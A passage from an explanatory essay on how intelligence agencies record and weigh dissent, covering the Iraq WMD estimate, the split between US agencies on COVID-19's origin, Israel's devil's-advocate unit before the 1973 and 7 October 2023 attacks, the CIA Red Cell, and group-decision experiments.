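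The WMD Commission called the department's combination of views "a flawed analytical position". The national intelligence officer for nuclear questions asked about it at the coordination meeting but still did not fully understand the logic. Another former senior official said that it had "made sense politically but not substantively". The department's analyst at the meeting denied that anyone had put political pressure on the department, but conceded that it "didn't want to come out before the war and say [Iraq] wasn't reconstituting".

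If the department had based its position on its technical finding, two agencies would have opposed the nuclear judgment, including the government's leading authority on centrifuges. In January 2003 the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff asked what reasons there were, other than the tubes, to think that Iraq was rebuilding its programme, which was more or less the right question. CIA analysts replied with a paper pointing to the attempts to buy uranium in Africa. They described the reporting as fragmentary but left out the doubts about whether the documents were authentic.

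### Dissent lost in summaries

The government published a shorter, unclassified version of the estimate in the same month. The Carnegie Endowment found that it mentioned neither the dissents by the Energy Department and the State Department bureau nor the Air Force's disagreement about the purpose of Iraq's drones. The editors wrote "most analysts" instead, which would lead readers to picture a few individual dissenters, when the dissenters included the department that knew the most about centrifuges. The editors also cut the words "we assess" from the judgment that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons, which presented an inference as a fact. An appendix published by the Australian Parliament reproduces the excerpts that the White House declassified in July 2003 and highlights the words missing from the public version.

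Some secret papers also left out dissents. In December 2002 Iraq gave the United Nations a declaration about its weapons, and American analysts wrote an assessment complaining that Iraq had failed to explain the tubes and the uranium from Niger. The assessment's title called it "U.S. analysis", as if the whole government agreed with it. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Analysis of Iraq's Currently Accurate, Full and Complete Disclosure*, part of its 2004 report on pre-war intelligence, records that the assessment omitted the known dissents and that a version dated 17 December went to the President.

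A summary of the October estimate written for the President included the State Department bureau's dissenting view that the evidence showed "at most, a limited Iraqi nuclear reconstitution effort". The CIA also told senior officials more than once that the agencies disagreed about the tubes, but it presented the rocket explanation as probably an Iraqi cover story. The President's Daily Brief, a set of short intelligence articles that he receives each morning, was poorly suited to conveying such doubts. The WMD Commission noted that the Brief's headlines left no room for them, and that repeated articles on one topic could look like new confirmation when they came from the same source.

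There is no reliable public count of the officials and members of Congress who read the whole estimate before the war. The public could not read it even in the summer of 2004, more than a year after the invasion, when the CIA was still withholding all but 14 of its 93 pages, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents. The key judgments included the dissent, so their readers did not need page 84 to find it, but they could still pass over it. When the White House released its excerpts, the New York congressman Peter King put them into the Congressional Record as proof of the agencies' "consensus view" that Iraq was trying to rebuild its nuclear capacity (King, 2003), although the excerpts attribute that judgment to "most agencies" and print a dissent at length.

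### Brian Jones and the intelligence he could not see

The British government published its own dossier on Iraq's weapons on 24 September 2002. The Joint Intelligence Committee had been more careful about the tubes than the American majority. In March 2002 it reported that the IAEA thought the aluminium would suit centrifuges after some modification, but that there was "no definitive intelligence" of a nuclear purpose. The committee had taken advice from an outside expert on nuclear technology and from the Defence Intelligence Staff, which held much of the government's technical expertise on weapons. It expressed its uncertainty in the wording of the assessment, as British custom requires, and the dossier repeated that uncertainty. But the dossier's drafters left out the need for substantial re-engineering, and Butler's committee concluded that this made a nuclear purpose seem more plausible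 than it was.

The quarrel inside the British government concerned chemical and biological weapons. Brian Jones headed the branch of the Defence Intelligence Staff that analysed nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. He returned from leave on 18 September, six days before publication, and found his staff worried about the draft. The next day he wrote to his managers about his concerns. He questioned the handling of a report that Iraq could use chemical and biological weapons within 45 minutes. He also objected to the claim that intelligence "shows" Iraq had continued to produce chemical agents. He wrote that his branch had seen no intelligence that showed this, although it judged that Iraq had probably done so.

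Jones therefore disputed the basis for the judgment, not its direction. He would have signed a sentence saying that Iraq had "probably" produced chemical agents. His managers told him that another report justified the firmer wording, but that it was too sensitive for him to see. Only the Chief of Defence Intelligence and his deputy, neither of them an intelligence specialist, were to see it. Jones recalled in *There was a lack of substantive evidence* that the experts had all wanted careful caveats. The assurance about the unseen report was supposed to remove their reservations.

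The withheld report came from a new source of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6), which issued it on 11 September. The next day the service's chief told the Prime Minister, Tony Blair, about the source and said he was still unproven. The service withdrew the intelligence as unreliable in July 2003. Butler's Committee of Privy Counsellors accepted that the service had good reason to protect a promising informant, but concluded that it could still have shown the report to the experts, the few people in British intelligence able to judge both its reliability and its technical significance. Because they never saw it, the dossier was worded more firmly than the intelligence justified, and the service lost a chance to have its new source checked. The Joint Intelligence Committee had no reason to suspect that the experts had not checked the report.

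A majority can overrule a dissenter more easily with secret evidence than with an argument, because he can't answer evidence he hasn't seen. The American centrifuge specialists could attack the spin tests, but Jones could only record that he had not seen any intelligence to support the wording. His written record had an effect several months after the invasion. According to the Iraq Inquiry, which reported in 2016 on Britain's part in the war, the head of the Secret Intelligence Service sought permission to disclose the withheld report to Parliament's intelligence committee after Jones had given evidence to a judicial inquiry in 2003. Blair dismissed the concerns as "hardly earth-shattering", a description that Jones (2004) rejected in *What weapons dossier should have said*.

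### What the inquiries found

The Senate committee sided with the minority, expressly agreeing with the State Department bureau's alternative view. OnTheIssues lists among its conclusions that the intelligence did not support the judgment on Iraq's nuclear programme and that the information available before the war indicated that the tubes were for rockets. The Arms Control Association's *Iraq Intelligence Failures* reports that the committee was especially critical of the CIA's work on the tubes, and that administration officials had played down the dissents.

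The WMD Commission agreed that a fair reading of the evidence favoured rockets, but it spread the blame more widely, to the Army's rocket analysts and the Energy Department as well as the CIA and DIA. It found no evidence that politicians had pressed analysts to change their judgments. It concluded instead that analysts had let a reasonable suspicion harden into a presumption. Some took Iraq's statement that the tubes were for rockets as further proof of a nuclear purpose, since a guilty government would lie. No evidence from the Energy Department or anyone else could have changed the minds of analysts who reasoned this way. By March 2005, the CIA's analysts accepted that the tubes had probably been for rockets, but the agency had still not published a reassessment.

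Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion and thought that the Joint Intelligence Committee had been right to consider a nuclear use for the tubes. It also judged that Jones had been right on both of his complaints. To help others in his position raise concerns, it recommended giving the Defence Intelligence Staff access to the Staff Counsellor, who hears conscientious objections and dissent in the intelligence agencies in confidence. Jones had found a way to object, though, and while a counsellor could have passed on his worry, he needed access to the report to test it. The American dissenters had less need of a new channel because their views were already in print. The rules that Congress and the intelligence agencies adopted afterwards put more emphasis on making disagreements visible to readers.

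### Were the experts right and ignored?

The experts' record was mixed, although the case is often remembered as one in which they were right and the government ignored them. The Energy Department's engineers were right about the tubes, and most of the later evidence supports them. But the Army's rocket experts were wrong about rockets, and the Energy Department was wrong about the nuclear programme. Jones was probably wrong to think that Iraq had kept making chemical agents, since the Iraq Survey Group found no credible sign of it. The State Department bureau came closest to the truth, by relying on another agency's engineering and refusing to guess where evidence was missing. Even so, it judged that Iraq was making a limited nuclear effort, for which investigators later found little support.

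In October 2002, a fair reader of the full key judgments could have learned that the tubes were central to the argument for a new nuclear programme, as the bureau pointed out, and that the department that knew most about centrifuges doubted they were part of one. Those pages did not mention that Iraq had already built tens of thousands of rockets from identical tubes. The reader could reasonably have concluded that the tubes were at best doubtful evidence, that Iraq wanted a bomb, and that nobody knew whether it had restarted work on one. Given what inspectors had found in 1991, the reader could not reasonably have been confident that there was no programme.

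Inspectors returned to Iraq in autumn 2002. On 7 March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the IAEA reported that the tubes were unlikely to have been for centrifuges and that Iraq could hardly have managed the redesign. It had also examined the papers on the uranium deal with Niger and quickly recognised them as forgeries. Both pieces of evidence on which the agencies had disagreed were now discredited.

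The dissent was recorded, but there is no sign that it moved the estimate. Its effect on the decision for war is harder to establish, partly because the WMD Commission was "not authorized to investigate how policymakers used the intelligence assessments" (quoted in SourceWatch's *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*). According to Colby and Baker (2014), in *Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States*, the administration was already persuaded by 2002 that Iraq was a major threat it had to address. On 8 September, some weeks before the agencies finished their estimate, the National Security Advisor, Condoleezza Rice, said on CNN that the tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although the Energy Department had been writing the opposite for a year.

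If the dissenters had won, most of the case against Iraq would also have remained. The same estimate stated without qualification that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and the State Department bureau's alternative view covered only the nuclear programme. But the nuclear claim was the most frightening, and without it the administration would have had a harder time persuading Congress and the public, although nobody can show that this would have stopped the war.

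Butler's committee was surprised that British policymakers and intelligence officials did not re-evaluate their intelligence in early 2003, as inspections kept producing generally negative results. Perhaps the decision to go to war no longer depended on the intelligence. Another possible explanation is that analysts had come to take the failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq had hidden them well.

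## The origin of COVID-19: publishing a split between agencies

When American agencies could not agree on the origin of COVID-19, ODNI published the number of agencies on each side, whereas the public paper on Iraq had referred to "most analysts". ODNI's *Unclassified Summary of Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* gave the count in August 2021, after a 90-day review ordered by President Biden. Four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought the first human infection had most likely come from an animal. One agency thought a laboratory incident in Wuhan, the Chinese city with the first known cases, was more likely, and three agencies could not decide.

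Later evidence showed who had been right about Soviet bombers and Iraqi tubes. The origin of COVID-19 is still unknown, so nobody can tell which agencies are right, but we can still examine how much the published split helps a reader judge the dispute.

### The count from 2021 to 2026

| Date | Animal | Laboratory | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | two agencies | one agency | most agencies |
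| August 2021 | four agencies and the council (low confidence) | one agency (moderate confidence) | three agencies |
| June 2023 | four agencies and the council | FBI, Energy Department | CIA and one other |
| January 2025, if only the CIA moved | four agencies and the council | FBI, Energy Department, CIA (low confidence) | one agency |

The figures for May 2021 come from FDD (2021), a Washington think tank. Most of the shift in views that summer was towards an animal origin. The August summary did not name the agencies, but the one with moderate confidence was the FBI, whose director publicly confirmed its view in early 2023. In October 2021, ODNI released a longer version with a section setting out the case for a laboratory incident (Washington Examiner, *Intelligence community releases spy agency's 'case' for Wuhan lab leak COVID-19 hypothesis*). CBS News found that the 17-page document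 gave no new insight into how or where the virus had emerged.

Congress then passed a law requiring the agencies to declassify what they knew about the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory under suspicion. In its response, ODNI (2023) named the FBI and the Energy Department as favouring a laboratory incident, "although for different reasons", but did not give those reasons. Press reports that February had said that the Energy Department, previously undecided, had changed its view with low confidence because of new intelligence. The June report gave no confidence levels for any agency's view of the origin, so readers could see that the agencies were split five to two but not which judgments were firm.

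The CIA moved last, announcing on 25 January 2025 "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, though both remained plausible, according to HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that the change rested on fresh analysis of existing intelligence. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reported, citing a senior official, that in the last weeks of the Biden administration CIA director William Burns had asked his analysts to make a clear determination.

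If an agency thinks the odds are even and its director tells it to choose, it may pick a side at 53 per cent. The count of agencies on that side then rises by one, even though the agency's beliefs have hardly changed. The CIA did not publish its odds, so outsiders can't tell whether its shift was of this kind. Nor is it clear from the timing whether politics played a part. The announcement came in the first week of the second Trump administration, but Biden's own appointee had asked for the decision. Some readers mistook the CIA's judgement for a finding of fact. Science Feedback, a fact-checking group, criticised a Daily Mail headline declaring that, according to the CIA, the virus "DID" come from a Chinese laboratory.

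### Where the agencies parted

The agencies agreed on a good deal. None thought that China had developed the virus as a weapon, and all judged that Chinese officials had not known about it before the outbreak. ODNI's 2023 report also gave facts about the Wuhan institute that both sides could use. The institute's researchers had worked with SARS-like coronaviruses at a lower safety level than the danger called for. They had collected a bat virus 96.2 per cent similar to the one that causes COVID-19. A direct ancestor would have to be more than 99 per cent similar, and the agencies had no indication that the institute held such a virus. Several of the researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, but their symptoms fitted many diseases, so the agencies judged that the illnesses supported neither explanation.

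ODNI attributed the split largely to differences in how agencies weighed intelligence reports, scientific papers and the gaps in both. The gaps may matter most, because analysts who accept the same facts can still disagree about what a search would have found. If American intelligence would probably have noticed a close ancestor of the virus in the institute's freezers, its failure to find one counts against a laboratory origin, but the failure means little if China could easily have hidden it. The same reasoning applies to the failure to trace the virus to an infected animal.

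The reasons ODNI gave for each side in August 2021 were thin. The agencies that favoured an animal origin pointed to Chinese officials' lack of foreknowledge and the many ways an animal could infect a person. Lack of foreknowledge is good evidence against a reported accident but weak evidence against an unnoticed one, such as a mild infection in a laboratory worker. The FBI gave weight to "the inherently risky nature of work on coronaviruses", which makes an accident plausible but doesn't connect this virus to a laboratory.

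### Why agencies are not votes

Counting agencies overstates the number of independent judgements, because the agencies drew on much the same intelligence and scientific papers, and their analysts talked to each other. ODNI (2026) released internal emails showing that the National Intelligence Council held a weekly video call on COVID-19 for analysts from many organisations. One call in September 2020 included the CIA, the FBI, the military's medical intelligence centre and the Energy Department's Lawrence Livermore laboratory.

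If four agencies relied on one published study of the virus's genes and a fifth had its own source inside the Wuhan institute, the four-to-one split would rest on only two bodies of evidence, and an error in the study would undermine four judgments at once. Nothing public shows whether the real split looked like this. The Energy Department and the FBI reached the same conclusion "for different reasons", which might mean that two separate lines of evidence point to the laboratory. It might also mean that each finds the other's argument unconvincing, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

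The agencies also differ in how much science they can do themselves. In the emails, an official asked the group whether anyone with more technical expertise had examined a paper by Li-Meng Yan, a Chinese virologist who claimed that a laboratory had made the virus. The official's leaders were asking about the paper. An analyst at the State Department's intelligence bureau replied that he and a couple of virologists had read a version and that it was "nonsense". Livermore's first impression was that some of the science looked credible, but the lab wanted more time. In March 2020, an official standing in at the council's science and technology office had admitted that his molecular biology and genetics were "pretty thin".

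Another member of the council urged colleagues that month to set "a very high threshold" before concluding that anyone had engineered the virus. He added that he would first ask a trained coronavirus virologist who was undecided and perhaps leaning towards engineering. A tally of agencies omits that virologist's view and other disagreements inside agencies. The three undecided agencies of 2021 included analysts who favoured an animal origin, analysts who favoured a laboratory origin and some who thought the two equally likely.

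Corin and Kamb reported in *US intelligence agency's classified analysis offers detailed scientific view* that scientists at the Defense Intelligence Agency wrote in 2020 that the virus's genome was "consistent with the hypothesis" of an engineered virus that escaped. This claim is weaker than it sounds because, according to ODNI's 2023 report, standard techniques could modify such viruses without leaving a trace, so a genome with no sign of tampering would also be consistent with engineering.

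In May 2020 Livermore's analysts found that all the conditions for an accidental release of a modified virus existed at the Wuhan institute. US Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that they gave "equal weight" to three scenarios: a modified virus leaked, a natural virus leaked, or the virus spread from nature without a laboratory's involvement. If these weights are read as probabilities, a laboratory origin is twice as likely as an origin outside one. Livermore did not draw that conclusion, and its analysts may only have meant that all three scenarios deserved investigation. But the way analysts divide up the possibilities can determine which origin they seem to favor.

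Confidence levels should partly correct a count of agencies, because they rate the basis for each judgment. One agency with moderate confidence may have better evidence than five bodies with low confidence, and in August 2021 the FBI claimed a firmer basis than any of its opponents. But each agency rates itself, so a reader can't tell whether the FBI had stronger evidence or a lower standard for "moderate". In the dispute over Iraq's tubes, the Energy Department's engineers deserved extra attention because they could show their calculations, whereas the FBI published only a rating and, in the summary, one general reason.

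### Charges of suppression

The count would also be misleading if managers had changed an agency's position against the advice of its own scientists. James Erdman III, a CIA officer who had led an ODNI investigation into the pandemic's origin, alleged this to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in May 2026. He testified that CIA analysts had repeatedly concluded between 2021 and 2023 that a laboratory leak was the likely origin, and that managers had altered, buried or overridden their findings. He also claimed that the CIA had withheld records, retaliated against staff who helped him and monitored his investigators' computers and phones, as Reason reported.

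A CIA spokesperson called the testimony "dishonest political theater". Fox News' *CIA whistleblower points finger at intelligence leaders, Fauci for 'COVID cover-up'* noted that Erdman had co-founded Feds for Freedom, a group that emerged during the fight over vaccine mandates. That is a reason for caution, but he could still be right about what analysts wrote. US Right to Know, which has sued for records on the subject, reported that he admitted finding no explicit evidence of a coordinated cover-up. His account would help explain how the CIA changed its view in 2025 without new evidence. But managers may have reasonably judged that their analysts' evidence was too weak to support a conclusion. The testimony alone can't show which it was, but the drafts and the managers' comments on them would.

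On 18 June 2026, shortly before Tulsi Gabbard left office as Director of National Intelligence, her office published *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, which accused Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute, of manipulating the assessments and lying to Congress. Fauci had called accusations of a cover-up "preposterous" in 2024. He considers both origins possible but thinks the evidence leans towards a natural one, according to Çebi Demir (2026), in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress*.

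The emails released with the accusation support a narrower claim. Fauci briefed intelligence officials, and analysts circulated scientific material associated with him. In July 2021 officials discussed asking him to review the draft assessment, but decided against it because he was a likely reader of the assessment and many people would see a conflict of interest. Other officials at the National Institutes of Health gave analysts views that sometimes differed from his. ODNI referred the whistleblower's testimony to the intelligence agencies' inspector general.

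The title of Gabbard's statement states as fact that research in Wuhan caused the pandemic. No agency is known to have made such a strong judgment, and in the last published count, most agencies that took a side leaned toward a natural origin.

### Havana syndrome: a dissent with odds attached

Gabbard had withdrawn two other assessments earlier that month. They concerned Havana syndrome (officially "anomalous health incidents"), a set of symptoms such as vertigo and severe headaches that American officials first reported in Cuba in 2016. In 2023 the agencies judged it unlikely that a foreign adversary was behind the illness. In January 2025 most still thought this very unlikely, but two of the seven agencies that took part had shifted. One saw a roughly even chance that a foreign actor had used a new weapon to harm a small number of the people affected. The other saw a roughly even chance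 that a foreign actor had developed such a weapon, but thought its use in the reported cases unlikely. On the Directive 203 scale, at least 25 percentage points separate "very unlikely" from "roughly even". Readers could therefore see how far apart the agencies were and that the dissent covered only some of the cases, information the COVID-19 summaries never gave.

*Gabbard rescinds Biden-era intel assessments that were skeptical about 'Havana Syndrome'* (Lillis, 2026) reports that ODNI withdrew the assessments on the grounds that they left out relevant intelligence, suppressed alternative analysis, used an ethically flawed medical study and relied on "absence of evidence". The 2025 update included a minority view, which counts against the charge of suppression but can't rule out that intelligence was missing. Burns at first expected the investigation to implicate Russia, but changed his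 mind as analysts kept reporting that they had no definitive evidence. *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies* (Biddle, 2026) reported that a government task force was investigating the incidents in July 2026. ODNI withdrew the minority's judgment along with the majority's, including the only odds that the dissenters had published.

### What a published split is good for

A minister who read the August 2021 summary would have learned that the agencies disagreed, that both explanations were plausible, and what evidence might settle the question. ODNI said it would help to learn how an animal infected the first person, or to find proof that a Wuhan laboratory had handled the virus or a close ancestor before the outbreak. Reporting the agencies' views separately also helped keep readers from thinking the evidence was more conclusive than it was.

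The minister would not have learned how likely each agency considered its preferred explanation, which evidence the agencies shared, or whether their scientists agreed with the official position. Some of this has to stay secret to protect sources, but the probabilities do not, as the Havana update shows. With a probability from each agency and a note of which ones relied on the same main evidence, a reader could have seen whether the FBI's estimate differed greatly from the others' or just enough to favor a different explanation.

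The dissent's effect on policy is hard to find because the agencies never had a joint estimate of the origin for it to change. Safer laboratories and closer monitoring of animal viruses make sense under either explanation. FDD complained in 2021 that the Biden administration had no plan to compel China's cooperation, which the agencies considered necessary for a firm answer. In January 2025 an ODNI memo still treated the question as unresolved and proposed an independent study by a panel. When the memo became public, US Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reported that ODNI had not disclosed who would sit on the panel or whether anyone had ever set it up.

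## Devil's advocates and red teams: Israel's review unit and the experiments

Before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October 1973, Israeli military intelligence had long been confident that they would not. Its analysts believed that Egypt would stay out of a war until it had enough air power to support a ground invasion, and that Syria would not fight without Egypt. Israelis call this belief the *conceptzia* ("concept"). *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) reports that the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, found that the agency had received ample warning but ignored it until the morning of the attack because it contradicted the concept.

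Israel responded by giving the army's regional commands, the foreign ministry and the two civilian services, Mossad and Shin Bet, analysts of their own who could contradict military intelligence. On the commission's recommendation, military intelligence also set up a small office to argue against its own assessments.

### The review department

The office's official name is the review (or control) department. Israelis also call it *Ipcha Mistabra*, Aramaic for "the opposite appears to be true", or the devil's advocate. In *The Devil's Advocate*, Sternberg, Siman-Tov and Matza (2023) dislike the official name because the Hebrew word shares a root with "criticism" and suggests hindsight.

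By design, the department's head is a colonel who answers to the director of military intelligence, not to the head of the Research Division, whose papers he criticises. His memos go straight to the director's office and to all the major decision-makers, according to *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (Kuperwasser, 2007). The department can send its own paper to the same readers as the Research Division without anyone's agreement, whereas an American agency that dissents from an estimate has to bargain over the length and position of a footnote.

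Yosef Kuperwasser ran the Research Division until 2006, and the department's officers wrote papers arguing against his division's conclusions. They also wrote papers on sudden changes for the worse that nobody in the defence establishment expected. Kuperwasser describes the officers as experienced and creative, and says the analysts thought highly of them.

Sternberg and his co-authors had access to internal documents for their book. *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of the book from INSS, an institute in Tel Aviv, lists their four approaches: playing devil's advocate, shadowing the analysts, developing alternatives, and peer review. All four are hard to apply in practice because the analysts' arguments are often too vague to attack or are mixed together. Kent's negotiated sentences would have been just as hard to attack.

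INSS quotes the book as saying that the department was founded to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize". Doing this every week strains relations with the analysts, who may stop inviting the critic to discussions where he would learn what they are working on. The book therefore recommends more dialogue and less confrontation. It also reports that the department works best when the director trusts its head. This is insiders' impression and nobody has measured it, but if they are right, the department's independence depends partly on the director, whom it is supposed to unsettle.

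The department's record is mixed. In 2006 a missile hit an Israeli warship off Lebanon and killed four people. The crew had not switched on the ship's anti-missile system. Naval intelligence had denied that Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group, had such weapons. The devil's advocate had argued from the available reports that it did, according to Leiden Security and Global Affairs' *Devil's Advocacy and Cyber Security*. But the department's head said in 2008 that its contrary view had not often turned out to be correct. This doesn't prove that the department is useless, because a contrary view will usually be wrong if the main assessment is usually right. Sternberg and his co-authors judge the department by whether it makes analysts sharpen their arguments and state their assumptions. This is a reasonable aim, although it is hard to say what result would count as failure.

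Any analyst who sincerely disagrees with his or her own department's conclusions can use a separate channel, the "different opinion" memo. Kuperwasser says that senior officers do not criticise analysts who write these memos, but that analysts seldom write them. He suggests this may be because the official assessment already includes their opinions. Another possible reason is that ambitious junior officers worry that dissent would hurt their careers.

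Tamir Hayman, who directed military intelligence from 2018 to 2021, decided to make the department civilian. By the time of the Hamas attack, it consisted of one civilian and a few reservists, according to Hanauer and Connell.

### The warnings before 7 October 2023

On 7 October 2023 Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, invaded southern Israel, killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israel's leaders and most of its intelligence officers had believed that Hamas could not mount a large ground attack and was unwilling to give up the economic benefits of calm.

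The head of the review department had disputed this belief four times in the preceding weeks. He wrote to decision-makers in the army and the government on 21 and 26 September, spoke at an annual assessment meeting on the 26th, and repeated his case to the director of military intelligence on the 27th. He argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation, because Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia and because the Palestinian Authority, Hamas's rival, was recovering. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* takes this account from a letter he wrote in December, after the attack, so it is his own version, though the two written notes should make it easy to check.

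He was right about the direction of events, but he gave no date and the reported argument was about diplomacy, so even a general who believed him completely would not have known where to send troops. An Israeli headline that Hanauer and Connell cite quotes him as having imagined "terrorist attacks and kidnapping attempts", which is much less than an invasion.

Israeli intelligence found an early version of Hamas's invasion plan in 2018 and a detailed one in May 2022, which the army code-named Jericho Wall. Most senior officers who discussed the plan thought it was a guide for building up forces. Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* reports testimony that only two or three fairly junior non-commissioned officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. One of them, known as V., served in Unit 8200, which intercepts communications. Shortly before the attack, V. warned several officers by email, including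 the intelligence officer of the division guarding the Gaza border, that Hamas had rehearsed the plan and that "the sword is coming". A lieutenant colonel replied to V.'s warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me."

Soldiers who watched the border through cameras, most of them young women, reported men with maps examining the ground near the fence, at first once or twice a week and eventually almost constantly. Their superiors told them the men were farmers. According to Hanauer and Connell, one commander threatened a soldier with a court-martial if she kept talking about "nonsense".

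Accounts differ on how far up these warnings went. Ynet's *New revelations on Oct. 7 failures show incorrect assessments* reports that the director of military intelligence, the head of research and the commander of Unit 8200 all deny receiving V.'s document, but that another officer says he mentioned V.'s concern to the director three days before the attack. The chief of staff, Herzi Halevi, says he first heard of Jericho Wall after the war had begun. According to Israel National News, when Halevi visited the Gaza Division, the officer who had compiled the report on the plan was asked to prepare a new presentation, which left out the plan. So Halevi, one of the most important readers of any contrary memo, did not have the document that would have made it persuasive.

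Nothing in the public accounts suggests that anyone brought the two kinds of dissent together. The review department had the right to write to anyone, but it argued from grand strategy. V. and the border soldiers had the concrete evidence, but their warnings got no further than middle-ranking officers.

A few weeks before the attack, the army had also set up red teams to re-examine its basic assumptions about Hamas. At the end of September, the same week the review department's head was warning of a confrontation, the red teams largely agreed with the main assessment that Hamas's leader was pragmatic and did not want to escalate. A red team's agreement makes an assessment look more solid because it seems to have survived a challenge. Officials who doubted the review department's warning could point to a second group of critics who had found nothing wrong.

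In the early hours of 7 October, officers woke Halevi because of signs of unusual activity. One told him that intelligence officials were "unanimous that Hamas is in routine mode", according to Israel Hayom (2026). Halevi wrote himself a note, "Do not think this is nothing", and ordered a sceptical review of the prevailing assessment. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request for an alternative analysis on Gaza from someone so senior. Hamas attacked about three hours later. JNS's *IDF unit sent dramatic warning before Oct. 7* reports that an email with a further warning, sent the day before, had apparently never been opened.

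### What Israel's inquiries have found

The findings of the army's own investigation, published in part in February 2025, included a lack of critical internal review of estimates (Center for Israel Education, 2025). This is odd because the agency had a review department, red teams and a memo for dissenters, and it did carry out reviews, although they had no effect.

A panel led by Sami Turgeman, a retired general, then examined 25 of the army's inquiries. In November 2025 it blamed, among other things, a "lack of engagement" with Jericho Wall (Lappin, in *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness*). Ynet reports that the panel rated only nine of the inquiries as thorough and considered five unfit to learn from, including the one on the night before the attack. Another retired general, Roni Numa, is investigating how the army handled the Jericho Wall plan. The newspaper Al-Araby Al-Jadeed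 reported in July 2026 that his preliminary view is that the army had enough information and misread it for about a decade, under three chiefs of staff.

These panels answer to the army and do not cover the politicians, who also received the review department's notes. Victims' relatives set up a civilian commission, which heard some 120 witnesses and found in November 2024 that Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu had ignored "repeated warnings" (Africanews (2024)). Israel still had no state commission of inquiry on the third anniversary of the attack (Helm (2026), *Will Israelis ever find out what failures led to October 7 rampage?*). Much of what is public therefore comes from leaks and from people defending their own conduct.

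The officers who dismissed the warnings are also easy to judge unfairly, because after a disaster journalists look for the people who predicted it and nobody counts the false alarms. Lawfare partly blames Unit 8200 for failing to warn effectively with the detailed information it had. Some soldiers only reported what they saw, others said that something was changing, and a few were sure that an invasion was coming. They had no common scale of probability or confidence, so a busy senior officer could not easily tell whether a warning reflected strong evidence or nerves.

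Hanauer and Connell consider one civilian and some reservists far too few for the review department, but they doubt that any number would have persuaded leaders so attached to their assumption. The four warnings support that doubt. The dissent was recorded and widely circulated, but there is no sign that it lowered anyone's confidence before the last night.

### The CIA's Red Cell

*Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War* (Marchio 2023) describes how the United States, also in response to the 1973 war, tried to introduce devil's advocacy in the mid-1970s. George Tenet, then Director of Central Intelligence, created the best-known permanent group of critics in US intelligence, the CIA's Red Cell, within days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its small team of analysts was to think about what the rest of the agency was missing.

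The Israeli department usually starts from an existing assessment and looks for its faults, while the Red Cell more often picks a question that no one has asked. In August 2010 WikiLeaks published a Red Cell paper on what might happen if foreign governments came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". According to a notice on the paper, the group's task was to take a "pronounced 'out-of-the-box' approach" and provoke thought.

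The notice lets the group speculate without committing the CIA, and no analyst has to treat the paper as an attack on his own work. But readers also learn from it that the group may not believe what it has written. The group doesn't have to give a probability for its scenario, and a paper without one is hard to act on.

The Red Cell was a year old when the agencies wrote their estimate on Iraq's weapons. The Senate Intelligence Committee found in 2004 that the agencies had presumed Iraq's guilt so strongly that they did not use their formal mechanisms for challenging assumptions. Outsiders cannot judge whether the Red Cell has done better since then, because nearly all its papers are secret.

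### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth of the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues published two experiments in 2001 that compared appointed critics with people who really disagree. In *Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent*, small groups discussed a personal injury case. Some groups included a person who sincerely held a minority view, and others included a devil's advocate assigned to argue for it. The sincere dissenter led the others to think about the case more broadly, while the devil's advocate mostly led them to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

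In *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers tested three versions of the devil's advocate role, which differed in what the group knew about the advocate's own opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three. Telling people what the advocate really thought did not remove the disadvantage, so it seems to come from the role itself.

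In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making*, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers from companies and public bodies into groups of three and gave them a decision to make. In some groups, all three members had preferred the same option beforehand, while others had a real minority. Half of the groups used devil's advocacy. Groups tended to ask for further information that supported their preferred option rather than information that challenged it, and a real minority did more to prevent this than devil's advocacy did. The minority worked partly by making the group less confident, which is the second sense of "weight".

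In these experiments, appointed critics did worse than sincere ones. But Charles Schwenk's 1990 review of earlier experiments found that people made better decisions after devil's advocacy than after simply receiving an expert's recommendation. An agency whose analysts all agree has no sincere dissenter, so the comparison between an appointed critic and no critic may be the relevant one.

### Why people discount an appointed critic

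There are two main explanations for the difference. The first is that sincere dissenters often disagree because they know something the others don't. V. had listened to Hamas's exercises. Someone assigned to argue V.'s position from the general file could have reproduced the conclusion but not the knowledge behind it. Similarly, an official assigned to argue that a new AI model is more dangerous than its tests suggest cannot supply the laboratory records that worried an engineer at the company.

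Real disagreement can help even when the dissenter is wrong. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues showed this in 2006 with 135 groups of three choosing among four job candidates. Each member had only part of the information, and the group could find the best candidate only by pooling it. Groups that initially agreed on a weaker candidate almost never found the best one. When members disagreed, they found the best candidate more often, even if none of them had preferred that candidate at first, because they discussed the case more intensively.

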